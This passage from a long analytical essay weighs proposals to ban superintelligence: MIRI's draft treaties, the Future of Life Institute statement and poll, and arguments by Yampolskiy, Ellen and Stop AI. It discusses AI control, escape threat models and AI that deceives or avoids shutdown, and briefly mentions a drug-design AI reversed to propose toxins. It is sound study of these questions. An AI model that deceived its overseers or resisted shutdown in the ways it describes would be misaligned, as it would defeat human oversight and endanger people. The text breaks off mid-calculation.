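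The third remark is about what would happen to ordinary people if everything went well. It probably comes from a question session on the podcast Bankless. The LessWrong post *Transcript* recorded the session so badly that a reader complained about the errors. Yudkowsky imagined "beings of light" living in a computing fabric powered by the sun. He said that perhaps people would be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres reads this as a callous proposal to get rid of us. The mention of sentiment suggests that Yudkowsky meant something milder, that people would have moved elsewhere and would keep the Earth because they were fond of it. But he was thinking aloud, and the phrase is careless at best.

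In the same passage, Yudkowsky questioned whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary human child once people could have a "transhuman" one, and compared the ordinary child to "a very crippled child". He did see a case for letting a living person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. So he seems to have imagined humanity ending because people stopped having children like themselves, without anyone having to die. That would still be terminal extinction. His comparison is also the closest he comes to the old eugenicists, because it ranks children by ability and suggests that parents do wrong by having the less able kind. But he did not propose that any government should stop them, and government coercion was what mattered most to the people who were sterilised.

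The website, however, calls wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" and compares people who would kill everyone for the sake of their vision to supervillains. It criticises Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, for asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. Yudkowsky and Soares think the machines would probably leave behind a lifeless universe. So Torres's claim that the two "don't actually care" whether our species goes extinct is too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares care about the people alive today and about what comes after them, though they would not insist that it be human.

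### What a family tree can prove

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the intellectual ancestry of every TESCREAL ideology, it would not follow that those ideologies are wrong. Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and nobody rejects a medical trial for using them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about utopia to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, so if ancestry could refute an argument, it would count against the critics too.

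Still, someone who learns that a movement grew out of eugenics has a reason to check whether it continues to assume that a single number measures a person's worth. The answer may be different for each of the movement's ideas. The claim that parents ought to have the most capable child they can is close to what eugenicists believed. The claim that a machine with the wrong goals would resist being switched off has no such connection, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

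The evidence about people and money is weaker than the evidence from quotations. A donor who funds both malaria nets and AI research shows that he supports both causes, but not that everyone who accepts his money shares his view of the future. Globaia acknowledges that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. If so, the ideologies may explain why the companies began, but ordinary motives such as salaries and rivalry may be enough to explain why they continue.

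### Opponents under one label

Truthdig reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI developed as fast as possible, once described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Brennan points out that Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree on very little, since Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths and Yudkowsky thinks building it now would kill everyone. Brennan still finds the label useful for identifying assumptions they share, including that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. In the same way, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they had in common. But Brennan complains that Torres assumes anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all, when someone can easily worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

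Torres answers, in a line DAIR quotes, that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That similarity matters more than any disagreement about timing to someone who wants no posthuman future at all, but timing matters a great deal to almost everyone else. If two engineers want a bridge in the same place, and one would open it before anybody has checked the bolts, the people who have to drive across it will care which engineer is in charge.

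Many people who fear superintelligence share none of the seven outlooks. Bill Joy wanted to give up the technologies that the extropians loved. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral. Torres rejects all seven outlooks and still agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building one. That agreement is good evidence that the claim doesn't depend on the seven outlooks.

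### A permanent ban

Torres concludes that governments should permanently ban all efforts to build superintelligence. Relying on Yampolskiy, Torres argues that nobody could control such a machine, and adds that even a controlled one would lead to the end of our species. Torres wants to stop the work out of love for humanity and the planet, "not to buy time" for safety research. Torres also says that companies will have spent about $1.5 trillion on the race in a single year, money that could have gone to health care, ending poverty and restoring ecosystems.

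The doubt about control, if it is right, should persuade transhumanists too. The fear for our species is a weaker argument for a ban, because people who could control a superintelligence could in principle use it to cure cancer and forbid it to make posthumans. Torres could reply that the people most eager to build it want posthumans and would be the ones giving it instructions. That is a strong reason to keep it out of their hands, but the argument would be much weaker if a government that most people trusted were in charge.

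Torres has also criticised Yudkowsky for being willing to risk nuclear war to enforce a halt. Brennan replies that Torres's own moratorium would also need some threat of force. The review doesn't explain how governments would enforce a permanent ban, which they would have to do for much longer than with a temporary one. Brennan is less fair in calling Torres's position a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres did write in 2021 that people should "slow down or completely halt" further innovation, and Brennan rightly answers that for most of history only about half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today. But governments can ban superintelligence and keep incubators and vaccines, and the 2025 review calls for free health care for everyone.

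For now, Torres and MIRI could support the same treaty. They would disagree about MIRI's idea of ending the halt with the help of people whose intelligence has been enhanced. To Torres, that would look like eugenics again and the first step towards the posthumans that the ban was supposed to prevent.

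## 2025: a ban with conditions for lifting it

The treaty that Torres and MIRI could both support exists in two drafts. Yudkowsky and Soares put the first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In November, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a longer version built around the United States and China. Both drafts set out in detail how to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but neither has a test for ending it. In October, the Future of Life Institute had published a single sentence that gave two conditions for lifting a ban and did not mention enforcement.

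### What the treaty would forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to limit how capable an AI could be, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. The drafts therefore limit the amount of arithmetic used in training, which inspectors can count. Both forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are simple arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the limit, and by 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could give them only a little further training.

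Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so someone secretly training a model on them would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. But if researchers found a method that did the same job with a hundredth of the arithmetic, the training would take only a week. Both drafts therefore restrict research on more efficient training. MIRI would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites.

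Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME did not call for a ban on research into better algorithms. The research ban brings him closer to Bill Joy, who wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The book's website admits that "something would be lost" if the law also stopped individuals from owning more than a few unmonitored chips.

Scher and colleagues write that the ban would last "potentially decades", or as long as it takes to solve the main problems of alignment. But the first draft has no exception for a safe superintelligence. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly benevolent machine could do that too, so governments would have to change the treaty before anyone built one.

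The drafts also differ on who could loosen the limits. The first would let a majority of a fifteen-country council raise the training limit, while the second would give the United States and China a veto each. A majority rule makes it harder for one country to keep the ban going forever, but easier for a group of impatient countries to end it too soon. MIRI's version also includes a conference every three years to review the agreement, where governments could ask whether they still needed it.

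### More intelligent people as the way out

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a ban could last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, perhaps just by studying existing models, or that somebody would get past the inspectors. They also think that staying at humanity's present level permanently would be "a poor choice", even if it didn't require a tyranny. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, spoke more warmly of superintelligence in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He said that building a superintelligence people could steer safely would be the greatest thing humanity could do for its future, and added, "I want that future."

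Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a way out before the ban stops holding. They favour using biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent, and having those people solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?* explains the reasoning with the example of alchemists, who were often sure that they knew how to turn lead into gold, and were wrong. Such mistakes usually do little harm, because the experiment fails and somebody tries again. With superintelligence the first failure could kill everyone, so the researchers would have to know beforehand whether their method worked. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would stop expecting things to work when they don't.

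Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that such foresight is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very few observations. But he also spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded, so even he could be wrong about which of his ideas would work. More intelligence would probably help researchers find a solution to alignment, but it is less clear that it would let them recognize when they had found one, and the plan depends on both. Yudkowsky and Soares call the prospects "very uncertain" and also want governments to invest in other ways forward that don't involve AI.

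They think enhanced people would be easier to trust than an AI because such people would have the same kind of brain and basic emotions as everyone else. They would raise people's intelligence slowly and choose people who were already visibly kind. Still, they accept that it is reasonable to fear that such a group might seize power.

Another page of the site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, links to work on the methods Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind: selecting embryos, changing the genes that children inherit, and editing genes in an adult's brain. The first two would be slow. If the first such children were born in 2035, they would be ready to start research around 2060, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades to work after that. Editing adults' genes would be much quicker if it worked, but for now the case for it is mostly argument and speculation.

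Bioconservatives spent the 2000s opposing this sort of enhancement. George Annas and his colleagues wanted a treaty that would make all inheritable genetic changes a crime against humanity. Habermas's objection applies even better to this plan than to the cases he had in mind. He worried about a child whose parents had designed her to suit their own hopes, and these children would exist partly because the world needed somebody to solve alignment. One of them could still become a carpenter, but she might find it hard to forget what everyone had hoped she would do. Editing the genes of a willing adult avoids that problem, though Sandel would still see a drive to mastery in it.

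Yudkowsky and Soares propose to these opponents that people who disagree about enhancement first shut down frontier AI together, and argue later about whether governments should ban enhancement or subsidise it. A bioconservative who doesn't want to die has every reason to accept the shutdown. But the argument about enhancement can't wait for long. If the children need twenty-five years to grow up and the ban slowly weakens, work on the embryos has to start soon after governments sign, and the allies would start arguing about enhancement almost at once.

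In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) defends the plan for human intelligence amplification (HIA) with Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that since our present intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest level, raising it would probably reduce the risk. The first claim is doubtful, because a much less intelligent humanity could never have built advanced AI and would have faced no danger from it. Clever people also make the discoveries that would undermine a ban. The argument works better if a strong ban is already in force, because enhanced researchers would then have time to work on safety before anyone could use their other discoveries.

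### The statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that people will build it safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in".

The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, the Pope's adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates also signed. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 other names at the launch. The statement has since gathered about 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Mowshowitz reported that Soares would have written something different but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences,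 and Mowshowitz did the same.

People who sign for that reason may disagree about what they have signed. Stuart Russell, who was thinking of the conditions, told Hardin that he didn't regard it as a ban "in the usual sense". Mary-Anne Williams, who works on AI at the University of New South Wales, signed the same sentence but was thinking of the prohibition, and she described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

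They would also differ about what should happen next year. Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's most vocal critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own account a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during that time. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, companies could not have trained another model as large as DeepSeek-V3. Both are reasonable ways to implement the statement. Mowshowitz's would restrict AI development much less, but it requires somebody to notice that superintelligence is close before it arrives.

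### What scientists would have to agree on

The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be done safely, not only that it *can* be. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged Britain to lead the effort and paraphrased the condition with "can". Suppose every expert agreed in 2040 that a careful team could build a safe superintelligence in ten years, but two companies were racing to do it in three. Hunt's version would be met, but the original would not. To meet the original, scientists would have to agree about the people doing the work as well as the method, and they have no special expertise in predicting what companies and governments will do.

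They would also need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about an AI able to outperform people at every task. Of those who answered, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more, so most apparently put it lower. If a panel of the same people had voted on whether the risk was below 10 per cent, it might have allowed building to go ahead, although hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a similar risk of crashing. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

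Somebody would also have to choose the scientists who judge whether the ban can be lifted. Climate science has an intergovernmental panel that reviews the research, and governments could set up something like it for AI. But engineers at the AI companies, who know the systems best, would profit from lifting the ban, and scientists who had campaigned for the ban might find it hard ever to agree to end it. The problem would get worse with time, because after thirty years nearly everyone who understood the subject would have spent their career under the ban.

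### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he asked how anyone could prove that a superintelligence was safe without first building it. If nobody could, the ban would need an officially approved place to build and test one, presumably run by a group of governments. Those governments already have armies and police, and they would then have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

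Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he took the conditions to be a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. But the remark is consistent with the rest of Ball's argument, which objected to the conditions for lifting the ban. A permanent ban would need inspectors, but nobody would have to certify a superintelligence or be trusted with the first one.

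The signatories had asked for consensus, though, not proof. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most dangerous things. Another commentator, Simeon, replied that people can establish safety before building, and that governments already ban unsafe technologies without taking control of them.

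Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had a good theory of nuclear reactions, so they could calculate that it would not. Nobody has a theory like that for AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge when they say that nobody can predict what a new AI will be able to do. They accept much of Ball's premise but conclude that people should wait until they have such a theory.

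Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, saying people could first establish that they all cared about something and work out the details later. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the proposed ban to the one on child labour, which people rightly wanted before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce, which is true, since an inspector can see a child in a factory. But Tegmark's comparison was about asking for a rule before drafting it, which is plainly legitimate.

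Alexander also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz added that if the only alternative is to build a superintelligence as soon as anyone can, signing up to that isn't pleasant either. Whether Ball or Alexander is right depends on how likely a rushed superintelligence is to kill everyone. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 per cent could reasonably fear a government monopoly more, but that would be very hard to defend at 50 per cent.

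MIRI's proposed treaty shows that a ban doesn't need the kind of institution Ball described, at least while the ban lasts. Governments would monitor chips, and none would be allowed to build a superintelligence. The difficulty comes when the ban ends and somebody has to build one first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" working in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. Ball might say that this is still the officially approved project he warned about, even if its staff are more intelligent.

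### What the public told the pollsters

Along with the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll, which Bryson Gillette describes in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It described "superhuman AI" and its possible benefits and dangers, then asked how the technology should be developed.

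The press release reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and Fortune repeated the figure in nearly the same words. That figure combines two groups: according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent thought it should be developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

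The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both groups. It also reports that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, in answer to a separate question. For AI that matches human experts, 17 per cent answered "never" and 40 per cent wanted proof of safety first. For superhuman AI, more people answered "never" and fewer wanted proof of safety first, the answer closest to the statement.

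Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. In all, 16 per cent favoured development, so the 95 per cent includes about 11 per cent who wanted companies to go ahead in the normal way, as well as everyone who was undecided.

Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent wanted superintelligence never to be developed or to be developed only once it is safe, against 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. Better-informed people may be more cautious, but the quiz covered whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone who had read a lot about the dangers would have scored well for that reason.

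Suppose scientists one day agree that superintelligence will be safe. If that satisfies the 34 per cent, they and the 16 per cent already in favour make up half the public. If another 16 per cent, whose answers were ambiguous, also support building it, the total is 66 per cent. It is unclear whether that would count as "strong" buy-in. With 30 per cent still opposed, a government could decide either way, depending on whether it wanted to lift the ban. These figures come from one week in 2025, and people may change their minds. They also cover only Americans, and the signatories didn't say whether the Chinese or Nigerian public would have to approve too.

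Companies can also try to produce public buy-in. Kokotajlo remembered people at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it. An honest campaign of that sort would be legitimate, but the condition could also be met by marketing that persuades people without informing them.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Few would have met them in advance. Most people were probably not ready to fly in 1903, and they came to trust aeroplanes by watching them land safely for decades. Under a worldwide ban, the public could not gain that kind of experience with superintelligence. People would have to trust the scientists' word or judge from weaker AI. By 2025, most people were worried by the AI they had.

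### Whether the signatories want the conditions met

Bengio and Soares see the conditions as something to work toward, while Johnnie Moore, Stephen Fry and Yuval Noah Harari see no need for superintelligence at all. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, said that pursuing superintelligence threatens to undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity". A perfectly controllable superintelligence might still do that, so scientists' agreement might not reassure her. Williams thinks medicine, science and education can all advance without an "uncontrollable" superintelligence, which leaves open what she would think of a controllable one.

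The Future of Life Institute supports a stricter ban than the one in its statement. It wants a moratorium of at least fifteen years, continuing until developers can guarantee safety, intend widespread benefit, and have taken part in a public decision-making process. If a ban began in 2027, and the scientists agreed and the public approved by 2035, the statement's conditions would be met, but the institute would want to wait until at least 2042. The first enhanced children in the earlier example would then be seven years old, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably still be telling everyone to wait for them. Moore might want to keep the ban regardless of what the children found.

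## 2023 to 2026: the case for never building superintelligence

Some people who want to stop superintelligence see no point in conditions like the Future of Life Institute's, because they think nobody could ever meet them. Some think that even a safe superintelligence would be bad for people, and some think that narrower AI can provide most of the benefits. Torres and the protest group Stop AI hold the first two views.

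### Whether anyone could control it

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complained that researchers were trying to control superintelligence without first showing that it was possible. He distinguished four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it stops on the hard shoulder. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym because the exercise will do her good. Yampolskiy argues that people give up safety under explicit control and give up control under delegated control, and that the options in between guarantee neither.

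He argues against explicit control with a paradox, in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying. The contradiction is real but harmless. A soldier given the same order would ask the officer what she meant, and the order wouldn't show that armies are uncontrollable.

He also argues that nobody could predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But controlling something doesn't require predicting everything it does. Someone playing against a champion chess program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that it will win without cheating. Similarly, people would need to know that nothing a superintelligence did would harm them. That is much harder to know about a machine that can act anywhere in the world than about one that can only move chess pieces.

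Yampolskiy's strongest argument, which lies behind his comparison of safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, is about time. He argues that the makers of a superintelligence would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises of this argument from his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. They found that the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, agrees with Yampolskiy about what AI can do now and also thinks extinction would be unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

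Suppose a superintelligence had a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping control each year. The chance that it would escape within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent, and over a long enough time escape would be almost certain. But the risk might fall. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total could never exceed 2 per cent:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

So Yampolskiy's argument works only if the danger keeps recurring. This is plausible for a machine that rewrites itself and that nobody understands, but he hasn't shown that it is true of every possible superintelligence.

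Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2008, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky also said that if people had 200 years to work on the problem and "no penalty for failing at it", he would feel very relaxed about their chances. He wants a halt because he thinks the first serious mistake would leave no chance to try again, which is a reason to delay superintelligence rather than forgo it forever.

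Yampolskiy concluded that a safe design for superintelligence "doesn't exist". Yet in the same paper he recommended only limited moratoriums, partial bans and more money for safety research. He hoped these measures would make AI safer, even if it could never be completely safe.

### What the proofs cover

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to prove the title's claim mathematically. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could tell whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that simulates T and harms somebody if T stops. The checker would classify the new program as harmful exactly when T stops, so it would solve Turing's problem. Since no program can do that,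 the checker can't exist.

The proof applies to a checker that has to judge every possible program. Yampolskiy himself notes that it works "only for arbitrary programs". An engineer has to judge only the program she is building, and she can choose to build one that is easy to judge. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" once clearly will.

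Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, built a reply on this distinction. They agreed that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argued that developers could start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They also described a simpler method, in which a judge program checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The system would then always satisfy the judge, as long as the AI and the judge were both certain to finish running. To guarantee this, an AI that acts in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last, would need a step limit.

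They admitted that writing the judge is the hard part. If a superintelligence proposed a new drug, a judge that looked only for known poisons would approve it even if it caused cancer twenty years later. A judge that could foresee such effects might have to be nearly as capable as the superintelligence, and then somebody would have to check the judge. So the mathematics doesn't rule out a safe superintelligence, but nobody has shown how to build one. Today's developers also train their systems instead of assembling them from proven parts, and training is much closer to the case that the impossibility proofs cover. The proofs are therefore a better argument for banning superintelligence built with present methods than for banning it permanently.

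In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors leave open whether anyone could design a superintelligence that acts on its own and is assuredly safe, or whether there are "fundamental reasons why it is impossible". They would use a "Scientist AI", a system that has no goals of its own, to help find out. If this research showed that it was impossible, that finding would be the best argument for keeping a ban on superintelligence, even though the research was meant to help end one.

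### Machines that maintain themselves

In June 2023, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, offered a different argument that AGI cannot be kept safe. In *The Control Problem*, he explained the ideas of his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry. They define AGI as machinery that learns and that can make and maintain its own parts without people. To keep it safe, a control system would have to detect its effects on the world, compare them with what people need, and correct the harmful ones. Ellen argues that the system would miss many effects at every step, because the world is far more complicated than any model of it.

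Some of the effects it missed would help the machinery spread. Suppose chip factories last slightly longer where the air contains less oxygen, because metal corrodes more slowly there. Factories that happened to remove oxygen would survive and be copied more often, even if no machine had planned to change the air. Machines can tolerate or need conditions that would kill us. Factories melt silicon at about 1,400 °C, for instance, while people need temperatures close to room temperature. Ellen concludes that the planet would gradually become unfit for people, within 500 years by Landry's estimate, whatever goals the machines started with.

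One reader replied that this scenario was plausible but not the logical necessity Ellen had claimed, since machines could, for example, use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with people. Ellen answered that the outcome would depend on which machines get copied most over centuries, and that a system for correcting errors would remove only the errors it could detect.

The human body faces a similar problem, because any of its trillions of cells that starts dividing without restraint will leave more descendants than its neighbours. The body's defences usually keep such cells under control for decades, although they often fail in the end. Bowhead whales are much larger and can live for two centuries, so better defences than ours are possible. This suggests that control against selection can last a long time, but it doesn't show that it can last forever. Ellen and Landry may be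 right about some self-maintaining machines, but they haven't shown that their argument applies to all of them.

Ellen thinks that if nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the chance that AGI kills everyone, that uncertainty is enough reason for people never to come "even remotely near" building it. He also wrote that he would love to learn that AGI need not be fatal, so he would regret having to give it up.

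### When safety research makes things worse

In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argued that safety research is harmful because it encourages people to continue developing AI. Relying on the journal version of Yampolskiy's paper, he claimed that all solutions will be leaky and that a superintelligence would find any hole, however small. Meanwhile, he argued, safety standards and government rules would reassure people that somebody would solve the problem in time.

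Three philosophers made a related argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). If an AI will eventually fail, and a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then postponing the failure may make it worse. For example, a company would probably withdraw an AI that made dangerous mistakes in one hospital. If safety work hid the same flaw for ten years, the AI might be running every hospital in the country when it failed. The argument depends on failure being certain, though. If safety work had a good chance of preventing the failure altogether, the risk of only postponing it would be a small drawback.

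Yampolskiy himself disagreed with Hunt, telling him that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt thought the rise was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. If somebody was going to build the AI anyway, a year of research that doubled the chance would save an average of 80 million of the world's eight billion people on Yampolskiy's figures, but achieve almost nothing on Hunt's.

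Hunt asked for a global pause while people held a "collective debate on AI safety". That is hard to reconcile with his premises, because if no real solution is possible, it would still be too dangerous to resume however long people debated.

### A protest group that rejects "until safe"

Stop AI is an American civil-resistance group that has blocked the entrances to AI companies' offices. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently, and it treats AGI as the step before superintelligence. In its proposal, written around the start of 2025, it argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". For the same reason, it opposes building AGI to cure cancer.

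No experiment could show that anything will stay safe forever, since every experiment ends. But people also rely on theories to predict what they can't observe. Physicists can calculate how much of nuclear waste's radioactivity will remain after ten thousand years, though nobody has watched it for that long. There is no comparable theory for AI, and Stop AI is right that a long record of good behaviour would not be a substitute, because a machine might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But Stop AI has not shown that such a theory is impossible.

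The group wants a new American agency to protect people from AI, and would require its members to believe that the control problem cannot be solved. If somebody did solve it, any member who understood the solution would no longer qualify. The rule makes sense as a defence against companies that want to lift the ban too early, but it also excludes anyone who could admit that the ban was a mistake.

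Stop AI wants to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, including all of today's leading chatbots. It says it would allow some tools built for a single field, but it would eventually limit the training of any neural network to a total of 10^12 operations. A laptop can perform that many within seconds, and hardly any useful AI could be trained with so few. The group compared this limit to the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but that computer could perform 80 trillion operations every second, so the group seems to have confused a speed with a total.

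### What could be wrong with a safe one

Stop AI also thinks that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". A perfectly safe superintelligence would end that too.

Yampolskiy compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, whose parents look after them well but don't let them run the house. He thinks we would have to choose between a helpful guardian and our freedom. Unlike babies, who grow up and take over from their parents, people might stay dependent forever.

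In a 2011 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of The New Atlantis, wrote that dependence on machines better than people would turn us into "beings dumber, weaker, and worse than ourselves", who had lost interest in politics, romance and each other. This is a prediction about how people behave when they don't need to do anything, and the evidence is mixed. Some people who retire early or inherit a fortune become idle and lonely, while others raise children, learn languages or run charities.

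Stop AI expects many people who enjoy their jobs to lose their purpose when machines take over the work. Millions of people still enjoy chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but their enjoyment doesn't depend on anyone needing them to play. A nurse's work matters to her partly because her patients need her, and if a machine could nurse them better, she could continue only by giving them worse care.

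Another objection is that superintelligence could weaken people's power to resist their rulers. Stop AI hopes to bring 3.5 per cent of Americans, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, because the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that movements of that size have usually succeeded against governments. They succeed partly because governments need soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and workers, who can strike. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and enough robots would need neither, so protest would lose much of its force. An AI that refused a tyrant's orders would solve this problem, but Yampolskiy points out that the rest of us would then have lost control of it too. Someone who fears only this could accept a superintelligence once there was a trustworthy way to share control of it.

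Religious objections are harder to satisfy. In January 2025 the Vatican published a note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, which warned that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI could be more seductive than the old idols because it seems to speak. The note welcomed many uses of AI and did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. But having experts certify a superintelligence as safe would not answer this worry, and the temptation to idolize it would presumably grow with its abilities. Certification would not answer Johnnie Moore's moral objection either.

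Some secular signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also had worries beyond safety. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Yuval Noah Harari warned that superintelligence could destroy the "operating system of human civilization", and Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". A machine could replace people without harming any of them, so both men might still object to superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe.

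### What narrower AI could do

Williams argues in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* that AI already helps people diagnose diseases, make scientific discoveries and teach, all without superintelligence. The best example is AlphaFold, a program that has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's developers trained it with less than a hundredth of the computing that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

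However, past benefits are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could add. Somebody in 1900 could have listed the nineteenth century's great achievements and noted that none had required an aeroplane. Ageing may involve so many interacting processes that single-task tools would make only slow progress against it. Williams favours a conditional ban, and her argument supports that better than a permanent one, because it shows that we would lose less by waiting than people fear.

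Narrow AI isn't always safe either. Yampolskiy thinks developers can make it safe because it has a limited number of choices, like a tic-tac-toe program. But in 2022 researchers reported that they had reversed the aim of an AI built to find drugs, and that within six hours it had suggested 40,000 molecules likely to be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Yampolskiy also suggests replacing a single general AI with a collection of narrow ones that could together do the same work. A collection that did everything a superintelligence could do might be just as hard to control.

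### Whether a ban could last for ever

A permanent ban would have to survive improvements in technology. Stop AI accepts that any limit on computing will have to come down as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 10^26 operations and costs $100 million. If better algorithms cut the number of operations tenfold every five years, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost after 25 years would be

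$100,000,000 ÷ (100,000 × 1,000) = about $1

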